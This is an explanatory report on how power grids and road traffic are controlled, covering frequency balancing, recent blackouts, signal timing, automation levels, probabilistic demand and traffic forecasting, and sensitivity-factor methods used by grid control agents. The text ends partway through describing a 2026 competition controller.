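# AI agents that balance power grids and route traffic: when they must hand over to human operators, and how their safety can be assured

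## How power grids and road networks are controlled today

Power grids and road networks need continuous control because many users share them and demand changes by the minute. Simple devices in the field make most of the adjustments, and trained operators in grid control rooms and traffic management centres handle the rest. Network companies and researchers are now adding software agents, which are programs that observe a network, choose actions, and either carry them out or propose them to an operator. An agent may rely on mathematical optimisation, on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, usually in a simulator) or on a language model. Which tasks an agent could usefully take over depends a good deal on what the existing equipment already does and how fast it does it.

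### Balance and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to equal consumption from second to second. Engineers call this balancing and monitor it through the frequency of the alternating current, which should stay near 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets that continent's reliability standards, compares each interconnected grid to one large machine with every generator turning in step. The grid's frequency corresponds to the machine's speed. If a power station fails, the spinning rotors of all the others at first supply the missing energy, and they slow down together. Too much generation speeds them up. Because frequency is practically the same across the whole grid, a generator can respond to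 a failure a thousand kilometres away without receiving any message.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, sets the normal frequency band for continental Europe at 0.05 hertz either side of 50. When a generator fails, several layers of control respond in turn, on overlapping time scales that NERC gives roughly as follows.

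| Layer | Time scale | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Rotating masses release stored energy, by physics alone |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | Governors on generators raise output as frequency falls |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Central software, with some help from operators, brings frequency back to target |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Operators and markets line up fresh reserves |

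A governor works like cruise control in a car. It stops the fall in frequency but does not reverse it, so the secondary layer must restore the frequency. The EU regulation requires primary reserves to reach full output within 30 seconds in continental Europe and 10 seconds in Great Britain, and allows 15 minutes to correct the imbalance.

Secondary control rests on a small calculation. Each balancing area computes its area control error (ACE), in megawatts:

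ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

A further term, usually close to zero, corrects for meter error. B is the area's "bias", a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz that sets how much the area should help its neighbours when frequency is off target. In NERC's worked example, an area with a bias of −50 has agreed to import 300 MW but is importing 310, while frequency is 60.01 hertz. The error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high, because the high frequency accounts for only 5 of the 10 MW it is importing beyond the agreed amount. Automatic generation control (AGC) software repeats this calculation at least every six seconds and signals power plants to raise or lower their output, without an operator approving each signal.

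### Overloads, cascades and the N-1 rule

A balanced grid can still fail if too much power flows through too few lines. Current heats a line, the metal expands, and the line sags towards whatever is underneath. Every line therefore has a thermal limit, and a line at or near its limit is called congested. Protection relays are devices that measure current and voltage at the ends of a line and open the circuit breakers when they detect a problem. They clear a short circuit in a fraction of a second, but usually wait for a preset delay before disconnecting an overloaded line.

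Opening the breakers protects the line but does not reduce demand. The power shifts at once to the remaining paths, in proportions set by the network's electrical properties. If one of those paths then exceeds its own limit, its relay trips too, in a sequence called a cascade.

The main defence is N-1 security, the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single major component. Computers test this by simulating each loss on a list in turn. The EU regulation uses the same test to define grid states. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would stay there after any loss on the list. In the alert state, it is still within its limits, but at least one listed loss would push it outside them, even with the available countermeasures. In the emergency state, the grid is already outside at least one limit. A real failure uses up the safety margin, so operators must then rearrange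 the grid until it could survive another.

*Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), an investigation for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, reconstructs the blackout from relay logs. The day was very hot, and air conditioning made up around a third of consumption. At 12:09 a 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro short-circuited on vegetation and tripped. Twelve minutes later the same thing happened to a line between Albania and Greece. Power surged onto weaker lines, and within about half a minute three of them had tripped at about 120 to 130 per cent of their limits, too fast for any operator to step in. Voltage sagged for two more minutes and then collapsed. The logs record fifteen further disconnections in under seven seconds, including four lines at one Bosnian substation that opened within 35 milliseconds of each other. Bosnia and Herzegovina lost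 all of its load, Albania 97 per cent, Montenegro 72 per cent and Croatia 26 per cent.

Operators had twelve minutes between the two short circuits to intervene, but they did not know they needed to. The N-1 calculation ran automatically every 15 minutes and raised no alarm. Montenegro's network company did not model a possible failure of the Albania–Greece line, because its detailed model of the grid ended there. Better software using the same data would presumably have missed the danger too. ENTSO-E also found that old automation made things worse while working normally. Transformers adjusted automatically to maintain the voltage for local consumers, which lowered the voltage on the high-voltage lines.

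The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a different kind of failure, in which voltage was too high instead of too low. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), three large groups of generators, totalling about 2,000 MW, disconnected within 20 seconds. Within four seconds of the last disconnection, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but operators switched them by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some consumers to save the rest, operated but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

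Relays, governors and AGC all predate modern machine learning by decades, and they handle nearly everything that must happen within seconds. Operators make the slower decisions, which affect a wider area. They decide which power plants should change output to relieve congestion (redispatch), which lines or substation connections to switch so that power takes another path (topology actions), how to hold voltage, and how much reserve to keep. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes the tools for this work: remote measurement and control of equipment, a program that estimates the state of the whole grid from incomplete readings, another that runs the N-1 simulations, and alarms. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms.

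Operators' work is also getting harder. Signe Svensson, who studied transmission control rooms through interviews and questionnaires, found that a more volatile power system has shifted operators' tasks from monitoring towards action. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, attribute this to wind and solar power, whose fluctuating output causes more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins.

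### Signals, corridors and traffic centres

The basic unit of road control is the signal controller, a box at the junction that decides which movements get a green light. It works in phases, each of which gives one set of compatible movements the right of way, then shows yellow, then briefly holds every direction on red. The yellow and all-red periods together form the change interval, which gives vehicles time to clear the junction before conflicting traffic sets off. A shorter change interval would let more cars through per hour but would also cause collisions.

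Some traffic signal controllers run to a fixed timetable, while others are "actuated", meaning they lengthen or skip phases according to detectors in the road. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) explained the logic in the first edition of its *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, which has since been replaced. Green lasts at least a minimum time, typically 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast main road, because drivers expect it and a very short green can lead to rear-end crashes. Where the only detector is some way back from the stop line, the minimum must also be long enough to clear the cars in between. This takes 3 seconds plus 2 for each car, so four cars need 11 seconds. After the minimum, green continues while vehicles keep arriving and ends when a long enough gap appears. If no gap appears and someone is waiting on another approach, the phase ends when it reaches a maximum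 green time. This limit also ends the phase if a broken detector reports a car continuously.

Traffic signals at nearby junctions work better when they are coordinated. FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring* notes that most systems do this with only three settings. The cycle length is the time for one full round of phases, the split is each phase's share of that time, and the offset is the delay between the start of the cycle at one junction and its start at the next. If two junctions are 400 metres apart, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 29 seconds to get from one to the other, so an offset of 29 seconds lets a platoon of cars reach the second junction on green. Many cities change these settings by time of day, and adaptive systems have adjusted them using detector counts since the late twentieth century.

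Operators at a traffic management centre oversee the signals. They watch cameras and detector data, choose signal plans for unusual conditions, post messages on roadside signs and send out crews. Like grid operators, they work over minutes and hours, but they have much less control over where the traffic goes. Drivers choose their own routes, many on the advice of private companies' navigation apps, and an app can send thousands of cars down a street when nobody at the centre has planned for it.

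### Levels of automation

In advisory mode, an agent proposes an action, and the operator decides and acts. In autonomous mode, the agent acts without prior approval within its operating envelope, the stated range of conditions and actions in which it may act alone. Escalation means the agent hands a decision, or a warning about one, to an operator.

Several scales already exist for grading such arrangements. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes the best known, which grades road vehicles from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At an intermediate level, conditional automation, the vehicle drives itself in defined scenarios and returns control to the human when it needs intervention. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, AI4REALNET, an EU project on power, rail and air traffic, uses three levels: full human control, human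 and AI learning together, and full AI control. Four levels are enough to grade the control of grids and roads.

| Level | Who decides | On the grid | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | The operator | Switching a shunt reactor by hand | Choosing a signal plan after a crash |
| 1. Advisory | The operator, from the agent's proposals | Software suggests ways to relieve congestion | Software suggests a diversion |
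| 2. Autonomous within an envelope | The machine inside its limits, the operator outside them | AGC moves power plants up and down | Software adjusts splits and offsets within set bounds |
| 3. Autonomous without handover | The machine, always | A relay trips a line | A conflict monitor forces a faulty junction to flash |

The examples at level 3, and AGC at level 2, are fixed-rule devices and programs rather than agents in the newer sense. Some of the simplest equipment on either network operates at the top level. A relay has complete authority over one circuit breaker, and engineers trust it because its rule is short enough to test thoroughly. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to risk, and the width of the envelope matters at least as much. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reports a related criticism from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who objects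 that one-dimensional scales imply that more automation must mean less human control, when designers can aim for a high degree of both.

The open question therefore concerns the decisions now at level 0, which cover a whole region and leave operators minutes to think. A few such decisions have reached level 1. TenneT, the Dutch-German transmission company, has a tool named GridOptions that gives operators evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room.

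### When control stops

The two networks differ most in what happens when a controller fails. A road junction has a safe stopped state. According to FDOT, Florida's transport department, the signals switch automatically to flashing lights when the controller malfunctions or shows conflicting signals. Flashing red means stop and flashing yellow means caution, and drivers work out the right of way among themselves. This slows traffic, and across a whole city at rush hour it would delay ambulances too, but a single junction can stay that way until a technician arrives.

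A power grid cannot be switched off harmlessly, because switching it off causes a blackout. After the Iberian blackout, restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, because crews have to restart a dead grid piece by piece and keep each piece in balance as it grows. An operator can switch off an agent that runs part of a grid, but the balancing and the N-1 checks must continue without interruption, so a simpler scheme has to be ready to take over immediately.

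### One evening peak

In a hypothetical European city, grid operators forecast a winter weekday's evening demand the day before and schedule power plants to meet it. From four o'clock, solar output fades while people turn on ovens and heaters, and central software raises the output of hydroelectric plants slightly every few seconds. At 17:42 a large generator fails. The grid's frequency dips, spinning rotors across the continent release a little of their energy, and governors stop the fall within half a minute. The central software returns the frequency to normal before six. Meanwhile, an operator brings another plant online to replace the reserve used after the failure.

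At 17:50 the N-1 simulation shows that, with power now arriving from a different direction, the loss of one line north of the city would overload the line beside it. Nothing is overloaded yet. The operator considers two remedies, a switching action in a substation and a redispatch, and picks the redispatch because it worked last month.

On the roads, the signal controllers switched to their evening plan at four, with longer cycles and more green time for traffic leaving the centre. At 17:45 a lorry breaks down on the ring road. Navigation apps start sending drivers through a residential district, where the side street gets its maximum green time in every cycle but the queue still grows. An operator at the traffic centre finds the lorry on camera, sends a recovery truck and looks for a stored signal plan that fits the situation. None fits exactly, so she uses the closest one and puts a warning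 on the roadside signs. Two streets away, a controller develops a fault and its lights begin to flash. Drivers edge across in turn until a technician arrives at seven.

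## Forecasting electricity demand and traffic

The power plant schedule, the reserve and the four o'clock signal plan in that evening peak all depended on forecasts. An agent running the same equipment would need the same forecasts and would act on them before anyone had much time to notice anything odd. It therefore needs to know how wrong the forecast for the next hour could be, as well as how wrong forecasts are on average.

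### Net load, queues and weather

Grid operators forecast net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, because they must cover it with the power plants, batteries and imports they control. Small solar installations blur this definition, because their output shows up on the network company's meters only as lower demand. British demand forecasts therefore now depend in large part on forecasts of sunshine. The *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) from NESO, Great Britain's system operator, gives an extreme case from 12 July, when solar output peaked at 15.8 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) and demand on the transmission grid fell to 12.9 GW, the lowest of the month.

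The main inputs to electricity demand forecasts are recent demand, the hour, the day of the week, holidays and the weather. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) compares forecasting models using Texas data that include sunshine for solar farms, wind speed at 10 and 100 metres for wind farms, and temperature and humidity for demand. Weather forecasts come from simulations of the atmosphere and, increasingly, from machine-learning models trained on decades of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning model in daily operation since early 2025.

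Traffic forecasters predict vehicle flows and speeds, and use these to estimate queues and travel times. They rely mostly on past detector readings and the time of the week. They usually forecast between five minutes and an hour ahead, less far than electricity forecasters, because a signal plan can change within a few minutes while a large power plant may need hours to start. A grid operator needs forecasts from minutes to days ahead. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts the charge left in batteries in five-minute steps for the next two hours, and in hourly steps for the next day and week (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, ERCOT, 2025).

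### How accurate the forecasts are

The simplest method is a historical average, such as the mean of past Tuesdays at 17:00. Statistical models improve on this by extrapolating from recent readings, and neural networks trained on local data can pick up more complicated patterns. The newest method is the pretrained time-series model. Developers train it on a large collection of series from many fields, much as language models are trained on text, so that it can forecast a series that was not in its training data ("zero-shot"). Chronos-2, a widely tested example with 120 million parameters, uses past readings and any available forecasts of related quantities, such as temperature. A company can also fine-tune it by training it a little further on local data.

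*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on day-ahead demand. *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues, 2026) tested Chronos-2 without fine-tuning on ten transport datasets. The table shows some of their results alongside NESO's operational record.

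| Forecast | Average error | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| British demand, day ahead, July 2026 (NESO) | 813 MW | 525 MW, average of the previous five Julys |
| British wind, day ahead, July 2026 (NESO) | 3.2% of capacity | 4.3%, average of the previous five Julys |
| California demand, day ahead (Kaljevic and colleagues) | 2.55%, fine-tuned Chronos-2 | 3.08%, best model trained only on local data |
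| New England demand, day ahead (Kaljevic and colleagues) | 3.23%, fine-tuned Chronos-2 | 4.02%, best model trained only on local data |
| San Francisco Bay Area road speeds, 60 minutes ahead (Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues) | 1.95 mph, Chronos-2 | 2.58 mph, historical average |
| Los Angeles road speeds, 60 minutes ahead (Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues) | 4.72 mph, Chronos-2 | 4.19 mph, historical average |

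The pretrained model, Chronos-2, did better in most of these comparisons, but in Los Angeles it did worse than a plain average. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suspect that the way congestion spreads between roads matters more there, and Chronos-2 has no map of the network. *UrbanFM* (2026) supports this explanation. Its model was pretrained specifically on urban traffic and, after training on a tenth of the local data, had an average error of 13.0 on a set of Californian road detectors. The best fully trained specialist model had an error of 14.9, an earlier Chronos model 21.3 and the historical average 26.2.

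Some published zero-shot scores also overstate how well the models forecast unseen data. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) found that developers had trained several of these models on datasets later used to test them. For Moirai, the overlap was 76 per cent of the test sets. Kaljevic and colleagues checked the published lists of training data and found no overlap with their own data.

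Britain's demand forecast error rose to more than 50% above its five-year average while the benchmarks were improving. NESO mainly blames solar output, because its newest solar models forecast well under clear or fully overcast skies but poorly when conditions change. Moving to new computer systems also caused faults in its old forecasting tools. NESO is rebuilding its demand models with machine learning, so the 813 MW figure is a poor guide to what current methods could achieve there. The good wind result is also limited as evidence, because high pressure kept winds low and steady for most of the month.

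### Quantiles and calibration

A probabilistic forecast gives several quantiles rather than a single number, so a controller can judge how much spare capacity to keep. If the 90th percentile of tomorrow's 18:00 net load is 31,000 MW, the forecaster estimates a one in ten chance that net load will exceed that level.

Models learn quantiles through a lopsided penalty. For quantile level q, forecast f and outcome y, the penalty is

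q × (y − f) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − q) × (f − y) if it is below.

At q = 0.975, the penalty for forecasting a megawatt too low is 39 times the penalty for forecasting a megawatt too high. Training therefore raises the forecast until only 2.5 per cent of outcomes lie above it.

A forecast is calibrated if, for example, its 80 per cent ranges contain 80 per cent of outcomes. Anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can check this by counting. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues checked Chronos-2's 80 per cent ranges and found that they contained 77 to 80 per cent of outcomes on most of their data, but 71 per cent on Los Angeles road speeds and 63 per cent on Shenzhen taxi speeds. Ranges should also be narrow, since a range from zero to infinity would always contain the outcome.

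### From a quantile to a reserve

California's grid operator, CAISO, has turned quantiles into something it buys. Since 1 May 2026 it has paid power plants and batteries a day ahead to stand ready to raise or lower their output if net load departs from the forecast. ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty* (2024), a set of answers from an industry webinar, explains how CAISO sizes these "imbalance reserves". Staff collect past gaps between the day-ahead and real-time forecasts, then estimate the 97.5th percentile for the upward reserve and the 2.5th for the downward one. The estimate depends on conditions. In CAISO (2024), a manual covering an older real-time reserve sized in a similar way, the formula for each of demand, wind and solar is

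uncertainty = A + B × forecast + C × forecast²

with separate constants for each hour of the day. A further calculation combines the three into a figure for net load.

Hildebrandt (2026) found in the *Department of Market Monitoring report* that the reserve requirement peaks in the early morning and early evening, when solar output is changing fastest. According to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026), pooling California with two neighbouring areas cut the upward reserve requirement by an average of about 510 MW, because the three areas rarely have their largest forecast errors at the same time.

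Before the new reserve existed, operators added a margin by judgement. They did so in 452 hours in July 2025 and 139 hours in July 2026, and the average adjustment fell from 835 MW to 125 MW. Some of this drop is relabelling, since what operators used to add is now bought under the formula, and the two summers differed. Still, part of the margin that operators used to set by judgement is now calculated.

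Suppose the net load forecast for 18:00 is 30,000 MW, with a 1st percentile of 28,600 MW and a 99th of 31,400 MW. To cover 98 per cent of outcomes, the operator holds 1,400 MW of upward reserve and 1,400 MW of downward reserve, plus any reserve the N-1 rule requires for a failed generator. If errors follow a bell curve, net load should exceed the forecast by more than the 1,400 MW of upward reserve in one hour out of 100, or about 88 hours a year.

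If the true spread is 1.5 times the stated one, the real 99th percentile is 32,100 MW and the reserve is 700 MW too small. Net load then exceeds what the reserve can cover in about 6 hours out of 100, or 530 hours a year, by an average of nearly 400 MW. The operator can often buy power at short notice to cover the shortfall, but that option would become less reliable with six times as many such hours. An error of about this size is realistic. The 80 per cent range for Shenzhen's taxis covered only 63 per cent of outcomes, which on a bell curve means the true spread was about 1.4 times the stated one.

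Extreme percentiles are hard to estimate because extreme cases are few. *Review of the Mosaic Quantile Regression* (2023), by CAISO's market monitor, noted that the real-time version of the method had about 205 weekend observations. Only five lie beyond the 2.5th percentile, and they largely determine the reserve. CAISO has tried to fix this by changing which past days it includes, with mixed results. Its *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis* (2024) found better coverage after staff stopped separating weekends from weekdays. Its *Imbalance Reserves Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (2025) found that two other ways of choosing the sample left several areas short of their target.

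### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around a forecast made by any method and guarantees how often the range will contain the outcome. It needs past cases that were not used to train the model.

To set a 90 per cent range for tonight's demand from 99 past evenings, the method calculates the size of the forecast error on each evening, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and picks the 90th. If that error is 1,000 MW, tonight's range is the forecast plus or minus 1,000 MW. In general, with n past cases, the method picks the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed rate of outcomes outside the range (0.1 in this example).

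If tonight is like the other evenings, its forecast error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 evenings, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is at least 90 per cent. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, though a poor model will produce a wide range.

The limit on forecast misses holds only if the evening being forecast is like the earlier ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the order of the evenings makes no difference to their probabilities. A heatwave breaks the condition, and so does a year of growth in rooftop solar. After such a change, forecasters can't use misses from March to put a limit on misses in July.

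Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. If a range covers 95 per cent of outcomes on six mild days each week and 60 per cent on the one hot day, its average coverage is 90 per cent, but it is least reliable when the grid has the least spare capacity. Forecasters can calibrate hot days separately, but this again leaves them with only a handful of cases. A 98 per cent range needs at least 49 past evenings, and with exactly 49, the largest past error sets its width.

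Adaptive versions widen the range after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. This keeps the long-run miss rate on target even when conditions change. But because the range widens only after a miss, the ranges for a daily forecast can stay too narrow for a week or more.

### When forecasts break

Kaljevic and colleagues tested how bad weather forecasts affect demand forecasts by adding random errors to their models' future inputs. With perfect inputs, fine-tuned Chronos-2 was the most accurate model, with an error of 1.67 per cent for New England's demand. With very large input errors, its error rose to 7.29 per cent, more than twice what it was when the model had no information about the future. TimesNet, a neural network trained only on local data, had an error of 5.17 per cent under the same conditions. Real weather forecast errors are probably more harmful than the simulated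 ones, because they tend to run in one direction for hours.

NESO's records show the same pattern in practice. Its largest miss in July 2026 was 4.1 GW, five times the average. On 22 July it attributed a bad day to wrong weather forecasts, IT faults and people behaving differently in unusual heat. Watt-Logic, a consultant's blog critical of NESO, calculated an average error of 675 MW over the 13 months to December 2025 and a maximum of 4,931 MW. If errors followed a bell curve with that average size, a miss that large would occur about once in 10,000 years. Even if a few of the readings are faulty, a reserve sized from the bell curve would be too small on the worst days. CAISO's *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty* (2023) compared two ways of sizing reserves and found that they gave similar coverage over long periods but very different coverage on the most extreme days.

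New large loads cause steadier errors. A data centre that draws 300 MW from its first day is missing from the historical data, so every forecast is 300 MW too low until someone corrects the model. In the worked example, this error would use up a fifth of the upward reserve. Large loads that respond to prices are even harder to forecast. ERCOT has built a separate machine-learning tool for them, along with an additional model for extreme weather.

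Some forecasts also change the behaviour they predict. Large customers in Texas have long paid transmission charges based on their demand at the grid's peak in each of four summer months. When they expect a peak, they cut consumption, and the peak shrinks or moves to another hour. ERCOT lists detecting these cuts as a possible use of machine learning. In Britain, NESO paid consumers to adjust their demand on ten days in July 2026, but did not include the effect of these adjustments in its day-ahead forecast.

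Drivers react to forecasts faster. Suppose a trip on the ring road would take 40 minutes if nobody heard a forecast, and that for every minute the forecast exceeds 20, enough drivers avoid the road to shorten the trip by half a minute. A forecast of 40 minutes then leads to a trip of 30, because drivers acted on it. Only a forecast of about 33 minutes would come true. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly drivers respond, including how many will crowd onto the same side street. The road benchmarks above cannot test whether a forecaster accounts for this response, because they score forecasts against recorded traffic, and the recorded drivers never heard the forecast.

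Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues warn that if many organisations use the same pretrained model, they will share its mistakes. This could reduce the savings from pooled reserves like California's, which depend on neighbouring areas' forecasts being wrong at different times.

### What the controller should receive

An agent should therefore receive a set of quantiles for each time step and a record of how often recent outcomes fell within the forecast ranges. For the evening in the worked example, the message might contain a middle forecast of 30,000 MW, a 98 per cent range of 28,600 to 31,400 MW, and a note that such ranges had covered the outcome on only 91 per cent of evenings in the past month. The agent could then hold more reserve than the range alone implies, or pass the decision to an operator.

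Hourly forecast ranges do not show how long an error might last. This matters because a battery can cover a 500 MW shortfall for one hour but perhaps not for six. Complete scenarios show the duration as well as the size of a shortfall. The Texas data that Za'ter and Hodge used include 51 scenarios for each wind farm's output, one for each run of a weather model started from slightly different conditions. An agent can test a plan against all of them.

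The range should also widen when an input is missing. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and Gerber, 2026) tested this by withholding weather data from forecasts for 200 local power lines, and found that the pretrained models adapted to the greater uncertainty. A heatwave outside the historical record is harder to handle because no input is missing. The message then needs a separate warning that today's temperature is beyond anything in the training data.

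## How software agents keep a power grid within limits

In the hypothetical evening peak, the grid operator chose a redispatch because it had worked the month before. An agent could compare that redispatch with hundreds of other remedies in a few seconds. It would need a model of how each remedy changes the flow on every line, a way to rank the results, and some protection against errors in the model.

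### The control problem

Engineers treat the task as a series of decisions at fixed intervals. At step t the grid is in a state x(t), which covers the connected lines, the flows and the output of every generator. The agent receives an observation o(t) of that state and chooses an action a(t). The state then changes:

x(t + 1) = F(x(t), a(t), w(t))

F stands for the physics of the grid and its protection relays, and w(t) for whatever the agent does not control, such as weather, demand and equipment failures. The agent's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions, should minimize the expected sum of a cost C(x(t), a(t)) over all steps.

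*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) addresses a typical version of this problem. The agent makes a decision every five minutes for a week, which comes to 2,016 decisions per run. It receives every line's loading, which is the line's current divided by its thermal limit, so a loading above 1 means an overload. It also receives the times of announced outages and a forecast for the next hour, given as single numbers rather than quantiles. The cost includes energy lost in the lines, paid changes to the output of power plants and batteries, and the damage from a blackout. A smaller part of the score depends on how much of the available renewable energy the grid uses.

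The agent has four kinds of remedy. Redispatch costs the network company money. Curtailment turns wind or solar output down and wastes the energy. Batteries can absorb power until they are full and supply it until they are empty. Topology actions, which change how the grid is connected, cost almost nothing. The agent can disconnect a line or split a substation by moving some of its connections to a second busbar, a metal conductor that links the connections attached to it. Power then no longer passes directly between the two groups of connections.

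Topology actions cost little to carry out, but choosing among them is hard. Standard optimisation methods handle a generator's output well because it varies smoothly, whereas switches are either open or closed, and their combinations multiply. A substation with ten connections allows 512 arrangements on two busbars, and two such substations together allow about 262,000.

### Two sensitivity factors on a three-bus network

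Agents narrow this choice with two sets of numbers that engineers have used for decades. The power-transfer distribution factor (PTDF) is the change in flow on a line when one extra megawatt enters the grid at a given bus and leaves at a fixed reference bus. A bus is a point where lines, generators and consumers meet. The line-outage distribution factor (LODF) is the change in flow on one line when another line disconnects, per megawatt the lost line was carrying.

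Suppose three electrically identical lines join a wind farm at A, a gas plant at B and a city at C, which serves as the reference bus. Power from A reaches C both directly and through B. The route through B is twice as long, so it carries half as much power. Two thirds of each megawatt therefore flows directly and one third flows through B. The wind farm produces 300 MW, the gas plant produces 60 MW, and the city uses 360 MW. The A–B line has a much lower limit than the others because of older equipment at one end.

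| Line | PTDF for A | PTDF for B | Flow | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/3 | −1/3 | 300 × 1/3 − 60 × 1/3 = 80 MW | 60 MW |
| A to C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 300 × 2/3 + 60 × 1/3 = 220 MW | 320 MW |
| B to C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 300 × 1/3 + 60 × 2/3 = 140 MW | 200 MW |

The A–B line is 20 MW over its limit. If the wind farm cuts its output by 30 MW and the gas plant adds 30 MW, the flow on that line changes by −30 × 1/3 + 30 × (−1/3) = −20 MW, which removes the overload. If a battery in the city, rather than the gas plant, replaces the lost power, the wind farm has to cut 60 MW, because each megawatt it cuts lowers the flow on the A–B line by only a third of a megawatt. A battery beside the wind farm could store the surplus that would otherwise be wasted.

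The agent could also disconnect the overloaded line. The LODF predicts what happens next, and its formula follows from a thought experiment. Leave line e, which runs from i to j, in place, but inject x megawatts at i and withdraw them at j, with x chosen so that the flow on e becomes exactly x. All the added power then travels along e, and the rest of the grid carries the flows it would carry if e were gone. If e carried f before, this requires f + (PTDF(e, i) − PTDF(e, j)) × x = x. Solving for x and applying the PTDFs of another line k gives

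LODF(k, e) = (PTDF(k, i) − PTDF(k, j)) ÷ (1 − (PTDF(e, i) − PTDF(e, j)))

For the A–C line after the loss of A–B, this factor is (2/3 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 1. The A–C line takes over all 80 MW and carries 300 MW, within its limit of 320. The factor for B–C is −1, so its flow falls to 60 MW. Switching off A–B removes the overload without changing any generator's output, because the stronger A–C line had room for the power that A–B was carrying.

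However, the wind farm now depends on a single line. If A–C failed, A would be cut off from the city. The formula's denominator becomes zero for any line whose loss would split the grid in this way. This small network was not N-1 secure before the switching either, because losing A–C would have pushed 300 MW onto the 60 MW line. In a larger grid, the same switching action can make a secure network insecure.

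Both factors rely on the "DC approximation", which ignores losses, voltage changes and reactive power (the part of an alternating current that supports voltage but delivers no net energy). NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 review of topology software, puts the typical error at 1 to 2 per cent and the maximum at about 25 per cent. The full alternating-current (AC) equations take about 18 times as long to solve on a network the size of Britain's. Most tools therefore search with the approximation and check the best results with the full equations. This search cannot detect voltage problems like the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal. NESO found no tool that could handle thermal limits, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale.

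### From the first competitions to the 2026 controller

Much of the research on grid agents grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions built on a simulator from the French transmission company RTE. Entrants submit software that must keep a simulated grid running while demand changes and lines fail, and in 2021 the software also had to raise alarms for a human operator. A reinforcement-learning agent won an early round. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) adapted a method best known from chess and Go, in which a neural network guides a search through possible future moves. A later agent, developed from the 2023 winner, combined topology control with conventional optimisation and hand-written rules.

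The 2026 edition belongs to the EU project AI4REALNET. Its grid is divided into three regions and has 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. A line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three consecutive steps, or immediately if its load exceeds twice its limit. In each region, a simulated opponent occasionally disconnects one of a set of vulnerable lines, for two hours on average. It picks the most heavily loaded line four times as often as the least loaded one. At each step, the agent may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per region.

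The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in this contest uses no learned decision rule. It handles an ordinary step in this order.

1. **Assess the situation.** If no line is above 90 per cent of its limit, the controller restores curtailed wind and solar and moves power plants back towards their cheapest settings, provided a simulation shows that this is safe. Above 90 per cent, it makes small preventive adjustments or waits. If the simulation predicts a loading of 1.3 or more, it starts a full search.
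2. **List candidate actions.** The search draws on a library of 907 substation arrangements that relieved stressed grids in earlier simulations, plus simple new arrangements near the overloaded lines. The LODF supplies up to three lines that the controller could safely open. Further candidates raise or lower generators, charge or discharge batteries, and curtail wind and solar near the problem.
3. **Optimise the continuous settings.** A separate program calculates the best mix of redispatch, curtailment and storage for the present topology. It predicts each new flow as the measured flow plus the PTDFs times the change in injections, and aims for a loading of at most 0.95. Its objective penalises leftover overloads most, then curtailment, while redispatch and storage are cheap. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optimum in which the calculation could get stuck.
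4. **Simulate ten minutes.** The controller applies each candidate once in a simulator that uses the full AC equations, then does nothing for the second of two five-minute steps.
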